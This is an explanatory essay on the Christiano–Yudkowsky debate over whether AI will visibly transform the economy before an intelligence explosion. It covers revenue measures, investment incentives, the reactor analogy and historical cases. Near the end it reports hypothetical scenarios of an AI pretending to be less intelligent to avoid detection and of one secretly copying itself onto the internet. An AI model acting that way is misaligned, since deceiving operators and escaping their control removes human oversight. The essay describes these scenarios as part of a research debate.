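# The Profitability Argument: Must AI Transform the Economy Before an Intelligence Explosion?

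## What the argument claims and how it is measured

The profitability argument holds that AI will visibly speed up the economy in the years just before it sets off explosive growth. Its proponents reason that any AI system able to set off such growth will have had slightly weaker predecessors, and that these will have been very lucrative, so firms will have sold and used them on a large scale. The most discussed version comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. His premises are that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would change the world almost as much.

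Suppose a firm is a few months from finishing an AI system that could double world output within a year. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so the system would have to add another $118 trillion of goods and services in that year. If the firm's previous model was even a twentieth as useful, it could add about $6 trillion a year, and Christiano would expect customers to have been spending heavily on it and its rivals for some time. On the opposing view, the previous model may have earned a few million dollars or nothing, because it could not do the crucial work that the last round of improvement made possible.

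Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on the dispute, explains why the speed matters in practice. If the run-up to transformative AI is gradual, people will clearly see that something enormous is happening, and they will have time to test AIs slightly below human level and bring governments on board. If it is sudden, most people will still think transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives, and researchers will need to have their safety methods ready without any trial and error.

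### Terms

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that drives explosive growth or progress. A *precursor* is an AI system somewhat weaker than the one that starts takeoff, such as the firm's previous model in the example above. *World output*, or gross world product, is the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year.

Two further terms concern what a precursor is worth. *Run-rate revenue*, which fast-growing companies often announce, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *Value created* is what users gain from a product, including the part the seller does not capture as revenue.

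Run-rate revenue, value created and world output can differ widely. Suppose a software company with 1,000 programmers starts paying $100 a month per programmer for an AI coding assistant in December. The seller takes in $100,000 that month, so its run-rate revenue from this customer is $1.2 million, though it books only $100,000 for the calendar year. If the assistant saves each programmer ten hours a month, and each hour is worth $60, the value created is $600,000 a month, or $7.2 million a year. But if the company ships the same software as before and its programmers go home earlier, world output does not rise. The fee is one of the company's costs, and statisticians do not count it on top of the price of the finished software. Output rises only when somebody uses the freed hours to make something more that people buy.

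If a rival then offers an equally good assistant for $20, the original seller has to match the price, and its run-rate revenue drops to $240,000, though the programmers save as many hours as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who has been Christiano's main opponent on this subject, noted in their debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that competing firms may earn much less than the value they produce, and that better technology may do little to change this.

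Run-rate revenue also differs from the revenue a company books in a year, because it measures the pace of sales at one moment. The gap is widest when sales are growing fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its run rate at the end of 2025 as about $9 billion, in an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. It booked $4.59 billion for 2025 as a whole, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A run rate can still match the current pace of sales. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a run rate of over $47 billion, and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) puts its booked revenue for April to June at about $11.6 billion, a pace of $46 billion a year. Companies can also choose their own formula. Willison quotes a Reuters Breakingviews report that Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies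 monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two.

Revenue excludes a firm's internal use of its own AI. A laboratory that used its best model only for its own research would record no revenue from it, however much the model achieved. Christiano has suggested that cost might be a more robust measure, because revenue depends on accounting details such as whether a transaction takes place within one firm or between two.

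*Capability takeoff* is the speed at which AI abilities rise, and *impact takeoff* is the speed at which their effect on the world rises. The two are separated by *deployment lag*, the time between a system being able to do a job and people using it widely for that job. Christiano's measures are about impact, while the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast is mostly about capability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects about three years to pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, measured by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

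### Christiano's two yardsticks

The 2018 measure uses only world output. Takeoff is *slow* if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and *fast* otherwise. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, so it grows a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano expects the same pattern at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

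The word "complete" means that the four years must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise, nearly every takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles also lies inside several four-year spans in which output at least doubles, provided output does not shrink in the other three years. Growth of 10, 15, 22 and 30% in successive years would be enough, because 1.10 × 1.15 × 1.22 × 1.30 is just over 2. Growth of 3% a year right up to the explosive year would not, since four such years raise output by less than 13%.

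Christiano holds his own prediction with some doubt. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

The result of the 2018 test comes very late for anyone living through the run-up. Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this problem in 2021 when they looked for something to bet on. Christiano proposed a looser version, 10% growth in world output in a single year before any catastrophe, but conceded that even this might come too late to help. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win such a bet until the world had ended. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a year of rebound from the pandemic.

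In 2023 Christiano proposed measuring how much general AI systems earn in the years before explosive growth, which would give evidence sooner. He expected AI to have a large effect on total output only fairly close to the explosion, whichever side was right, but he expected AI revenue under the two views to diverge much earlier. On the slow view, general AI grows to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so automating the whole economy looks like a continuation of the existing trend. Twenty trillion dollars would be about a sixth of world output in 2025. On the fast view, Christiano put the figure anywhere from $10 million, for something like ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion, just short of the slow view. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC Color. That amount is within the fast view's range, and AI revenue would also have to pass it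 on the slow view.

The two measures do not quite match. AI could earn $10 trillion a year before world output had doubled within a four-year period, and a one-year doubling straight afterwards would then be a fast takeoff by the 2018 test. Christiano acknowledged this looseness and was willing to raise the top of the fast range to $100 trillion. A more basic objection is that believers in a fast takeoff never offered his range as a forecast. Some of them think the systems now on sale are not precursors of the AI that takes off, which will work differently, so they see no reason to count today's revenue for or against their view. Christiano replies that if systems of any kind transform the economy first, the takeoff was slow, whatever the last system is. That seems right by definition, but it leaves open how much can be inferred from a few tens of billions of dollars about a threshold in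 the trillions.

### What "slow" means

The word "slow" misleads many newcomers because it suggests decades of comfortable adjustment. If world output doubled in four years, it would be growing at nearly seven times the present rate. Astral Codex Ten's post on Davidson calls "slow takeoff" a misnomer and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

Both sides expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about what comes before it. Suppose it happens in 2040. On the slow view, the late 2030s are already a time of extraordinary growth, with AI in most industries and governments scrambling to respond. On the fast view, 2039 looks much like the years before it. "Slow" therefore means larger effects earlier relative to the explosion. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the explosion to happen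 later. The large effects they predict may therefore come at a later date than those he predicts.

Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, with no intervening period in which humans enjoy growth of 3,000% (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He was still willing to accept the 2018 test, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling. He would then argue that no four-year doubling comes before it.

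### Origin of the debate

The dispute goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. Hanson expected AI to arrive as the Industrial Revolution did, through many inventions over decades, and he thought the first AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers. Yudkowsky expected the process to take between hours and a few years, and to be driven in part by *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Machine learning then advanced much faster than brain copying, which made Hanson's version look less relevant. Christiano took over the gradualist side with the essay he published on his blog on February 24, 2018. Yudkowsky wrote a hostile running commentary on it in September 2021, and the two then debated it live in an online chat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky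 works, dates the exchange to September 14 and 15 and published the transcript on November 22 (MIRI 2021).

Neither man persuaded the other, but Christiano understood their disagreement better afterward. He now understood Yudkowsky to believe that somebody could come out of nowhere with a model able to end the world, but probably not with one able to earn a lot of money, because regulation and general sluggishness would hold back sales. Slow deployment is one of three main replies to the profitability argument. Yudkowsky's example was a company whose technology would also make a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car. The second reply is that firms may keep their strongest systems to themselves, either to use in their own research or to avoid the attention that a public release would bring. The third is that the profitable period may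 be short. Yudkowsky was willing to suppose that somebody sells a superhuman translator for six months and makes a great deal of money, but he thought this would not change the outcome.

Each reply can be checked against different evidence. Growth models, histories of earlier technologies, workplace experiments and surveys of firms are evidence about how long useful inventions take to raise output. Company revenue, investment and national accounts show how much AI earns and how much it has changed the economy. AI companies' release decisions indicate how willing a firm is to hold back a valuable system. Forecasters have also published scenarios, with specific dates, in which the profitable period lasts a few years or less.

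## The reasoning from profit, step by step

Christiano's argument starts with a claim about engineering and ends with a claim about world output. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. A slightly worse version of an AI system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody builds it earlier.
2. The slightly worse version is nearly as useful, because its designers are aiming at usefulness.
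3. If $X buys a system that could take over the world, then $X/2 spent six months earlier would have bought six months of huge profits, so somebody would have spent it.
4. Buyers adopt what pays.
5. The weaker systems are in use for long enough to raise world output visibly.

The argument fails if any one of these steps is false. Critics who say that deployment is slow reject the step in which buyers adopt whatever is profitable. That step also fails if firms keep their strongest systems to themselves, because buyers cannot adopt a product that is not for sale. If the profitable period is short, its effects have no time to show in world output. Critics also dispute the earlier steps, arguing that a nearly sufficient system may earn almost nothing and that investors may not see the opportunity.

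Christiano puts the probability of slow takeoff at about two in three. If slow takeoff required all five premises and they were independent, he would have to be about 92% sure of each. They are not independent, since a world with foresighted investors probably has eager buyers too, so 92% is only a rough guide to how much confidence the argument requires.

### A slightly worse system comes first

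Yudkowsky accepts Christiano's first premise but thinks it proves very little. In their exchange, he pointed out that evolution also produced an inferior version of us first, *Homo erectus*. A predecessor with 19 of the 20 key ideas need not have 95% of the ability, and it may have far less than 95% of the effect on the world.

Christiano replied that he had no strong view about how much of the technology the earlier systems would contain, and that his claim was about what they could do. If the last system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and the earlier one would have taken off first.

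That is a much stronger claim than the truism that everything has a predecessor, and it depends on how fast the systems improve. Christiano, Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra tried to put numbers on it in a conversation a few days later. All three agreed that an AI able to take off in two hours would come after one able to take off in two years, but they disagreed about how long after. Christiano guessed that the time an AI would need to take off by itself halves each year. He based this on the general pace of progress in hardware and software, because nobody has measured the time to takeoff of any real system. Two years is about 17,500 hours, so reaching two hours would take about 13 halvings, or 13 years, and the slower system would have finished taking off long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky expects a critical range of ability below which an AI never takes off, however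 long it runs, and above which it takes off quickly.

### Usefulness, and the case of chimpanzees and humans

The reason for the second premise is that AI companies want useful products. If general reasoning ability makes a product more useful, designers will include it as soon as they can, even if the first version is slow or expensive. General reasoning will therefore appear early in a weak form and then improve.

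The standard counterexample is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and diverged recently in evolutionary terms, but only humans build power stations. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology and much less than 10% of their impact. If AI development follows the same course, the system just before the one that starts an intelligence explosion could be worth very little.

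Christiano answers that natural selection never favoured usefulness in this sense. It favoured chimpanzees that were good at living as chimpanzees. A trait under steady selection tends to change gradually, while one that is not can change abruptly. For example, a phone maker that works on battery life will improve it a little each year, but the phone's quality as a doorstop may jump when the maker switches from plastic to glass. For most of evolutionary history, natural selection was largely not acting on scientific ability, whereas AI designers are working on it directly.

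*Continuing the takeoffs debate* divides this reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had always been optimizing for cultural ability, the ability to absorb other people's knowledge and build on it. The second is that people will continually optimize their AIs for whatever makes them more capable. A commenter on the essay objected that the developers' skill hardly matters. Natural selection did not favour culture, the commenter argued, because it brought no quick gains in reproduction. But culture is useful, so even clumsy developers would favour it if they judged their systems by usefulness. The commenter seems right about what developers would select for, but developers still have to find the changes that raise usefulness, and one of those changes may matter far more than the others.

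Yudkowsky replied that, however natural selection got there, it added a modest number of genes to an ape and produced a creature able to master nuclear physics, which no ancestor had needed. He concluded that some small changes in design bring large gains in general ability, and that an AI developer could come across one. He allowed that different methods might lead to more gradual progress, and he thought it very plausible that AI would become general earlier, and in a weaker form, than the biological comparison suggests. But he denied that this would give the world several profitable years, because developers could then give the new system a hundred times more computing power.

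Part of the disagreement is about biology. Christiano thinks the main difference between chimpanzees and humans is brain size, or more of the same changes already under way among primates. Yudkowsky thinks that better neural algorithms came first and made large brains useful. He pointed out that elephant brains are three to four times as heavy as ours. Cotra replied that they have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons, and Christiano added that they mostly serve to run a large body. Christiano also noted that brain size has been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, so whatever made larger brains useful must have appeared well before the first humans. Yudkowsky thought better algorithms would explain that equally well. He told Cotra that his views on takeoff would change if brain size turned out to be the main cause, but when she asked whether anyone had calculated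 how fast brains should have grown on that theory, he had nothing to cite.

Christiano also argued that there is a limit to how much the human case should shift our beliefs. Suppose we had thought in advance that, even if intelligence improves as gradually as other technologies, there was a 30% chance of a sudden jump in humans because natural selection was favouring other traits. The jump is then at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely if intelligence is inherently prone to jumps. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that intelligence is prone to jumps should raise that to no more than about 27%. With 3% instead of 30%, the limit is about 79%. Yudkowsky thinks explanations for awkward facts usually deserve low figures like 3%.

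*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, whose title refers to a sudden leap in AI's generality, argues that reusing earlier work would not give AI the kind of leap humans made when culture let them keep what earlier generations had learned. Developers now train each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses a multiple of the computing power of the one before. If the multiple is ten, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so reusing all of that would be a modest gain. This is a good reason to doubt that reusing earlier work would cause a jump, but it doesn't rule out a jump from a better algorithm, which is Yudkowsky's main worry.

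### Half the money, six months earlier

The third premise is about investors. Christiano argues that if somebody can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worthwhile for somebody else to raise $X/2 six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it. The earlier investor would have had six months of "absurd profits".

Suppose X is $100 billion. The earlier investor spends $50 billion and has to earn about $8 billion a month to get it back within the six months. A system that transforms the world should easily earn that, since world output is nearly $10 trillion a month. If the chance of success is one in ten, a working system would have to earn $500 billion over the six months, which is still less than 1% of world output. If the chance is one in a thousand, it would have to earn $50 trillion, most of what the world produces in that time,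 and a sensible investor would decline. The argument therefore holds even if investors have considerable doubt about whether the weaker system will work, but it fails if hardly anybody takes the possibility seriously.

The same reasoning applies to the $50 billion system. Somebody should have spent $25 billion on a weaker one six months earlier, and so on back in time. This gives a steadily rising series of investments that each pay for themselves, starting with the first system that can earn back its cost. The run-up is long and profitable if that system comes many steps before takeoff, but lasts only six months if it comes one step before. The profit motive alone doesn't determine the length of the run-up, which depends on how much a half-price system can do.

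Yudkowsky objected that the argument assumes half the training gives roughly half the ability, with no thresholds. He also thought it assumed the system would obey. In his view, a system strong enough to transform the world despite bureaucratic resistance would be dangerous enough to run out of control, and sensible people would hold it back until they could use it to prevent a catastrophe. An investor who foresaw this would not count on six months of profits. The objection is weaker for systems that do profitable but unspectacular work, which a company can sell without this worry.

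Yudkowsky also doubted that investors look as far ahead as the argument supposes. When he spoke with Christiano and others in September 2021, financial markets were falling on bad news about Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, which he had been reading about for several weeks. If markets with many traders and low barriers to entry can react that late, he asked, why should we expect foresight from the few firms able to fund a large AI project? Christiano noted that the market had fallen 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky said that he meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself. Evergrande is a fair example of investors reacting late, but a delay of several weeks would do little harm to an argument that gives them six months. For the objection to succeed, investors would have to miss the whole window or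 misjudge which kind of AI to fund.

### Why crowded fields should progress smoothly

Christiano thinks that large jumps happen mostly where few people are trying. A well-funded team can beat the best result in a field by a wide margin if that result came from a single programmer. But when thousands of well-paid engineers are already working in a field, they have found the easy gains, so the next improvement is usually small. Later in his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that small ideas with big effects become rarer as more people search an area.

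AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, was their main test case. The figures Christiano and colleagues discussed suggest that its first version was close to trend. Go programs had improved by about one stone (the game's unit of handicap) a year since 1980. AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. Its successor, AlphaZero, made a bigger jump. Christiano converted its rating into about 16 years of normal progress, achieved in roughly five years. After allowing for better hardware and flaws in the ratings, he estimated that it was about ten years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure and doubted that the older programs were as good as people had claimed.

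Christiano attributes DeepMind's ten-year lead in Go to money, since a large laboratory had entered a field where almost nobody had been paying for progress. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected trillions by the time of takeoff. No newcomer could outspend an industry of that size the way DeepMind outspent the writers of Go programs. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people spent $1 trillion on research in a single year after spending $100 billion in total before then.

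Yudkowsky answered that total spending is the wrong measure. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were already investing billions in better software, but no other team with that size and hardware was building a similar system. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with what the world spent on vehicles. Likewise, trillions of dollars could go into AI while almost nobody funds the approach that works. He borrowed the word "secret" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for a truth that people could discover but few have. In Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano's argument rules out such secrets, because it implies that nobody can spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before somebody else has spent $100 million on it.

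The atomic bomb, which Christiano regards as the closest historical case to what Yudkowsky expects, gives Christiano's argument little support. He first suggested that the bomb had taken a large part of US weapons spending, but corrected himself because the Manhattan Project, which built it, took only a couple of percent of munitions spending. The United States was spending the most of any country, and it built the weapon that mattered with a small part of its budget.

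It is also hard to say in advance which fields are crowded. In 1903, few people were working on powered flight, but a great many were working on transport. After any surprise, a defender of Christiano's view can define the field narrowly enough to say that it was empty. Christiano's best reply is that new approaches start weak and attract money as they improve, so they rarely have large effects before they become industries. He thought that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, was already well along that path in 2021.

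### Buyers and time

The fourth premise rests on self-interest, since a business that refuses a tool worth more than its price becomes less competitive than one that buys it. Christiano added that today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so there should be systems in between that take an intermediate time to deploy.

Yudkowsky thinks the main obstacle to economic growth is usually getting permission to build or sell things. He told Christiano that people can design a vaccine in a day but then wait years to sell it, so designing vaccines faster adds little. He made the same point about houses, which builders often aren't allowed to build, and about cars that can drive themselves in 99% of situations. Christiano and Cotra replied that the early growth would come from areas such as factories, solar panels, semiconductors, mining equipment, shipping logistics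 and software, where regulators interfere less and customers are other businesses. Christiano thought that AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue just by taking over existing technology research budgets.

That may be enough to make the companies very rich, but it makes the fifth premise harder to satisfy. If a small group of technology firms buys most of the AI, revenue can grow enormously before the rest of the economy changes. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a version of this in which the economy has one part driven by AI and another driven by everything else, and the AI part grows much faster from a small base. AI can then improve steadily for years and barely affect total output until it is close to the transformative level.

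According to Yudkowsky, the last premise requires a kind of AI that is general enough to double the world economy in four years, but not general enough to build something better and end the race. It must arrive at least four years before its successor, and competitors must not develop that successor any sooner. He saw no reason to expect AI progress to follow this pattern.

Christiano's reason is that AI should overtake people when it is about as fast as they are. Suppose that human researchers double AI's output each year. AI-driven progress will start to dominate when it also doubles output once a year, and it would be strange if it went straight from irrelevance to a doubling every ten seconds. After that, he expects the next doubling to take six months, the one after it three, and so on. Those intervals add up to a year at most, so the profitable years have to come before AI takes over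 its own research. But he called it unlikely but coherent that AI could replace researchers completely before affecting the physical economy at all, in which case the economic effects would come after the software explosion.

### Startups and the difference between expected and actual progress

One objection is that progress will not be smooth even if investors are rational. Small startups often succeed at things that large companies had the same incentive and more money to do. Yudkowsky knew of no forerunner of Amazon that shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much today, or of a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions.

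A defender can reply that we should look at all the startups together. Suppose investors put $10 million into each of 100 companies, 99 fail, and the other becomes worth $1.1 billion. The investors have made a 10% return on $1 billion, so they have not overlooked anything. This is a good defence of the investors, but one company has still gone from nothing to $1.1 billion with no successful predecessor.

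The same applies to timing. Imagine a breakthrough worth $1 trillion that is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 120 months. Its expected value to date rises by about $8 billion every month. But even if everyone knows the odds and invests accordingly, its actual value stays at zero until the month it arrives, then jumps to $1 trillion.

Christiano's best answer is that AI progress consists of many pieces. If the single breakthrough is replaced with 100 independent ones worth $10 billion each, their total value after five years will be about $500 billion on average, and it will fall between $450 billion and $550 billion roughly two times in three. Having more pieces makes the total grow more smoothly, but only if no piece is much larger than the rest. If one of the 100 is the ability to do AI research without human help, and it is worth more than the other 99 combined, the total will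 jump when it arrives.

History somewhat supports the view that the pieces are usually small. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large technological jumps appear to be rare. But it excludes cases where something works for the first time, because any measure that starts at zero must leave zero at some point. An AI that can do all of AI research alone might be such a case, or the last in a long series of AIs that could do more and more of it.

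Incentives can be used to predict what people will do about an opportunity they recognize and are free to exploit. If investors can see that a $50 billion system would earn $500 billion, and regulators let them sell it, somebody will very likely build it. This is a strong reason to doubt any scenario in which an obviously lucrative product goes unbuilt for years. But incentives don't ensure that a system that costs half as much to build will be half as capable, or that its successor will arrive only after the world has had time to use it. Those depend on the technology, so Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree completely about what investors want and still disagree about takeoff.

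## The objection that a nearly sufficient system may earn very little

Christiano's second premise is that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI would be nearly as useful. In his 2021 commentary, Yudkowsky objected that a system with 95% of the final design need not have 95% of the final impact, or even 10%.

An earlier system can fall short in two ways. It may have most of the parts but much less of the ability, as Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees do, or it may have most of the ability but much less effect, because some jobs reward only those who can do them completely. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. A firm selling the 66-point system would probably find some customers, but it would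 be unlikely to earn even a third of what the 200-point system would.

### The reactor analogy

Christiano also argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that even simple mathematical models of self-improvement don't show such gradual progress, and he used a nuclear reactor as an analogy to explain why.

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Yudkowsky compared factors of 0.999 and 1.001, which differ by a fifth of one percent. Suppose two reactors with these factors each start with a million neutrons:

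| Generations | Neutrons at 0.999 | Neutrons at 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368,000 | 2.7 million |
| 5,000 | 6,700 | 148 million |
| 10,000 | 45 | 21.9 billion |

After 5,000 generations, one reactor has about 22,000 times as many neutrons as the other. If a generation lasts a tenth of a second, that takes a little over eight minutes. Similarly, an AI that finds slightly less than one new improvement for each one it already has will eventually stop improving, while a successor with a slightly better design will keep improving without help.

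AI research differs from this calculation because human researchers would keep giving an AI new ideas, whereas nobody adds neutrons to these reactors after the start. Suppose each human idea leads the AI to *k* further ideas, each of those leads to *k* more, and so on. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. An AI with a *k* of 0.5 doubles the researchers' output, while 0.9 multiplies it by ten and 0.99 by a hundred. Reactor operators use the same relation when they start up with a neutron source inside, since they can tell from the rising neutron count that the factor is getting close to 1.

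An AI just below the threshold could thus be extremely valuable to a research laboratory. How long that period lasts depends on how fast *k* rises. If *k* rises by 0.1 a year, it takes five years to get from an AI that doubles research output (*k* = 0.5) to one that needs no help (*k* = 1). If developers can cover the same distance in a month by using ten times as many chips, the period lasts a month.

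Yudkowsky expects only a short period between mediocre and great self-improvement. He guessed about a month, or possibly an hour. His evidence was that humans went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolution. Astral Codex Ten also reasoned from evolution, using a conversion it called very forced. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI research since 1955, the seven million years that separate chimpanzees from humans correspond to about one year. On that scale, Yudkowsky's 10,000 years come to roughly half a day. There is no good reason to think the two histories run at proportional speeds, so neither figure deserves much weight.

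Astral Codex Ten also doubts that the reactor is a good model, because AI has no equivalent of lost neutrons. Any AI that can consistently improve itself will eventually become much smarter, so the question is how long that takes. The post imagines that Elon Musk replaces his brain with an equally capable computer that he can edit, becomes immortal and takes a year to find his first improvement. His second may take longer, because he has already found the easiest one, or less time, because he is now slightly smarter.

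If each improvement takes 10% less time than the one before, he completes six in the first five years, and the number grows without limit as the tenth year ends. If each takes 10% longer, he completes four in the first five years and seven in the first ten. This model has a threshold, but the two cases look much alike for several years. A self-improving AI may therefore cross a threshold without anything dramatic happening at first.

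### Amazon, Bitcoin and AlphaFold

Yudkowsky's business examples are about impact. He knew of no near-identical predecessor to Amazon or Bitcoin that was even a tenth as successful. This is convincing evidence that a near miss can be worth almost nothing to its owner. If one shop is 95% as good as another, most customers may still go to the better one. The examples are weaker evidence about whole industries, because people were buying from catalogues and other websites before Amazon became large. Yudkowsky granted that industries sometimes make money on the way to a major technology.

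Whether Bitcoin had a predecessor depends on whether we compare what systems do or how they are built. Yudkowsky himself mentioned e-gold, an earlier online currency that the authorities had made illegal. It did part of the same job with different technology. Christiano's argument concerns what earlier systems can do, so e-gold is a better comparison for it than a currency with 95% of Bitcoin's code. Bitcoin also took years to become valuable.

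AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is closer to the case in dispute. DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 about two years after the first version. Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, while the first version wasn't. Such a threshold is plausible, because a biologist who needs an accurate structure has little use for a nearly accurate one.

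Christiano said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for, and guessed that its value was fairly small. He would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, but a tenfold return, such as $1 billion from a $100 million program, would not surprise him if somebody had picked the example because it worked well. AlphaFold 2 proved very important to science, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that neither version of AlphaFold had had much effect on the wider world, so it is not an example of a sudden jump in economic output.

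He also described a threshold that would come from an AI's own planning. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would avoid doing anything suspicious, because its operators would catch it, but it could act once it was certain of hiding everything. In Astral Codex Ten's version, an AI's IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, so it pretends to be less intelligent for a year. Growth during that year would be lower than its abilities allow, but it is unclear how much lower, because an AI can hide its knowledge of weapons and still do excellent accounting.

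### Yudkowsky's own forecast

Yudkowsky forecasts ordinary growth until the end because he thinks world output tends to return to its path after sudden changes. He thinks only something like an AI building its own microscopic machines could push output off that path without regulators and institutions pulling it back.

Yudkowsky expects the decisive system to be a research prototype, because prototypes are usually far ahead of products. In one of his scenarios, a company is using an AI on a dozen internal experiments, where it helps to build smaller AIs. The company then has the next version work on its own design, and the result is substantially better. The excited developers increase its computing power tenfold. The larger system is intelligent enough to realize that it should hide its abilities, and it secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere on the internet. All of this could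 happen before the company had sold it to anyone. Yudkowsky stressed that his view doesn't depend on this story.

Yudkowsky's forecast allows other AI to earn a lot of revenue. He claimed that the decisive prototype might not be preceded by a system that had 90% of its technology and earned a trillion dollars. He thought this was possible in general and likely if the end came soon. When Christiano asked him to imagine 2031 without any dramatic breakthrough, he listed self-driving cars, a much better programming assistant and a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry. Such a world would have surprised him only mildly.

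### Christiano's answers

The reactor also illustrates Christiano's answer that an earlier, slower system would take off first. With a factor of 1.0001, the reaction takes 50,000 generations, or about 83 minutes, to grow as much as it would in eight minutes with a factor of 1.001. If the builders need more than 75 minutes to go from the weaker design to the stronger one, the weaker reactor will run away first.

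This is a good reason to expect takeoff to begin with the weakest system capable of it, and therefore relatively slowly. But it doesn't follow that systems below the threshold earn much, because the predecessor of the 1.0001 reactor may have a factor of 0.9999. To show that they would, Christiano needs a different argument, such as that they would amplify human researchers, or that AI is useful even when it can do only some jobs.

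His other answer is a prediction that if a world-ending AI can appear suddenly, products that earn $100 billion a year should too. Yudkowsky replied that regulators and slow institutions would hold back products but not a rogue AI. That explanation works better for medicines and houses than for software. He said that if he had to bet on a jump in income, he would choose something relatively unregulated, such as programming assistants or AI companions.

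Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn this into a bet on Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had released in 2021. Christiano guessed that its revenue would quickly reach somewhat less than $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or if it took a massive leap in two. They considered betting on whether revenue would grow smoothly or in jumps, but saw several problems. Programmers might adopt even a sudden improvement gradually, which would smooth the growth, and companies could create jumps by choosing when to release a new version.

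Ten million dollars doubled five times is $320 million. Anthropic alone, which sells programming tools among other things, booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC Color. That is about a hundred times as much, so Christiano's guess was probably much too low. But the industry took several years and many releases to reach this level, which is closer to the steady growth he expected than to a $100 billion product appearing suddenly.

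### Byrnes and the wrong ancestors

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the AI systems now on sale are the wrong place to look for evidence. They are large language models, which learn mainly by imitating human text. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that imitation gives them powerful abilities quickly but no clear way to get far beyond what humans already know. Byrnes expects superintelligence, meaning AI much better and faster than people at figuring out almost anything, to come from a different kind of algorithm that works more like the brain.

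His main evidence is that the human brain already runs such an algorithm. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and people have used essentially one brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets. Groups of people can also found a company and bring it to $1 billion in annual revenue without help from another species. In 2025 he judged that AI was nowhere near doing this alone, and he expects that language models never will.

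If he is right, the earnings of language models belong to a different branch of the technology. The true precursors would earn almost nothing, for several reasons:

- Customers would ignore them until they could do something that language models can't, and language models can already do a lot.
- By then, developers would have done most of the work. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch. Getting it to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it well past that took little extra work.
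- Training would be cheap. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system, so developers would have little need for revenue to pay for chips.

He puts the remaining research at 0 to 30 person-years and the remaining time at two years or less. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the research needed to close the same gap at millions of person-years. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument, his doesn't require AI to improve itself.

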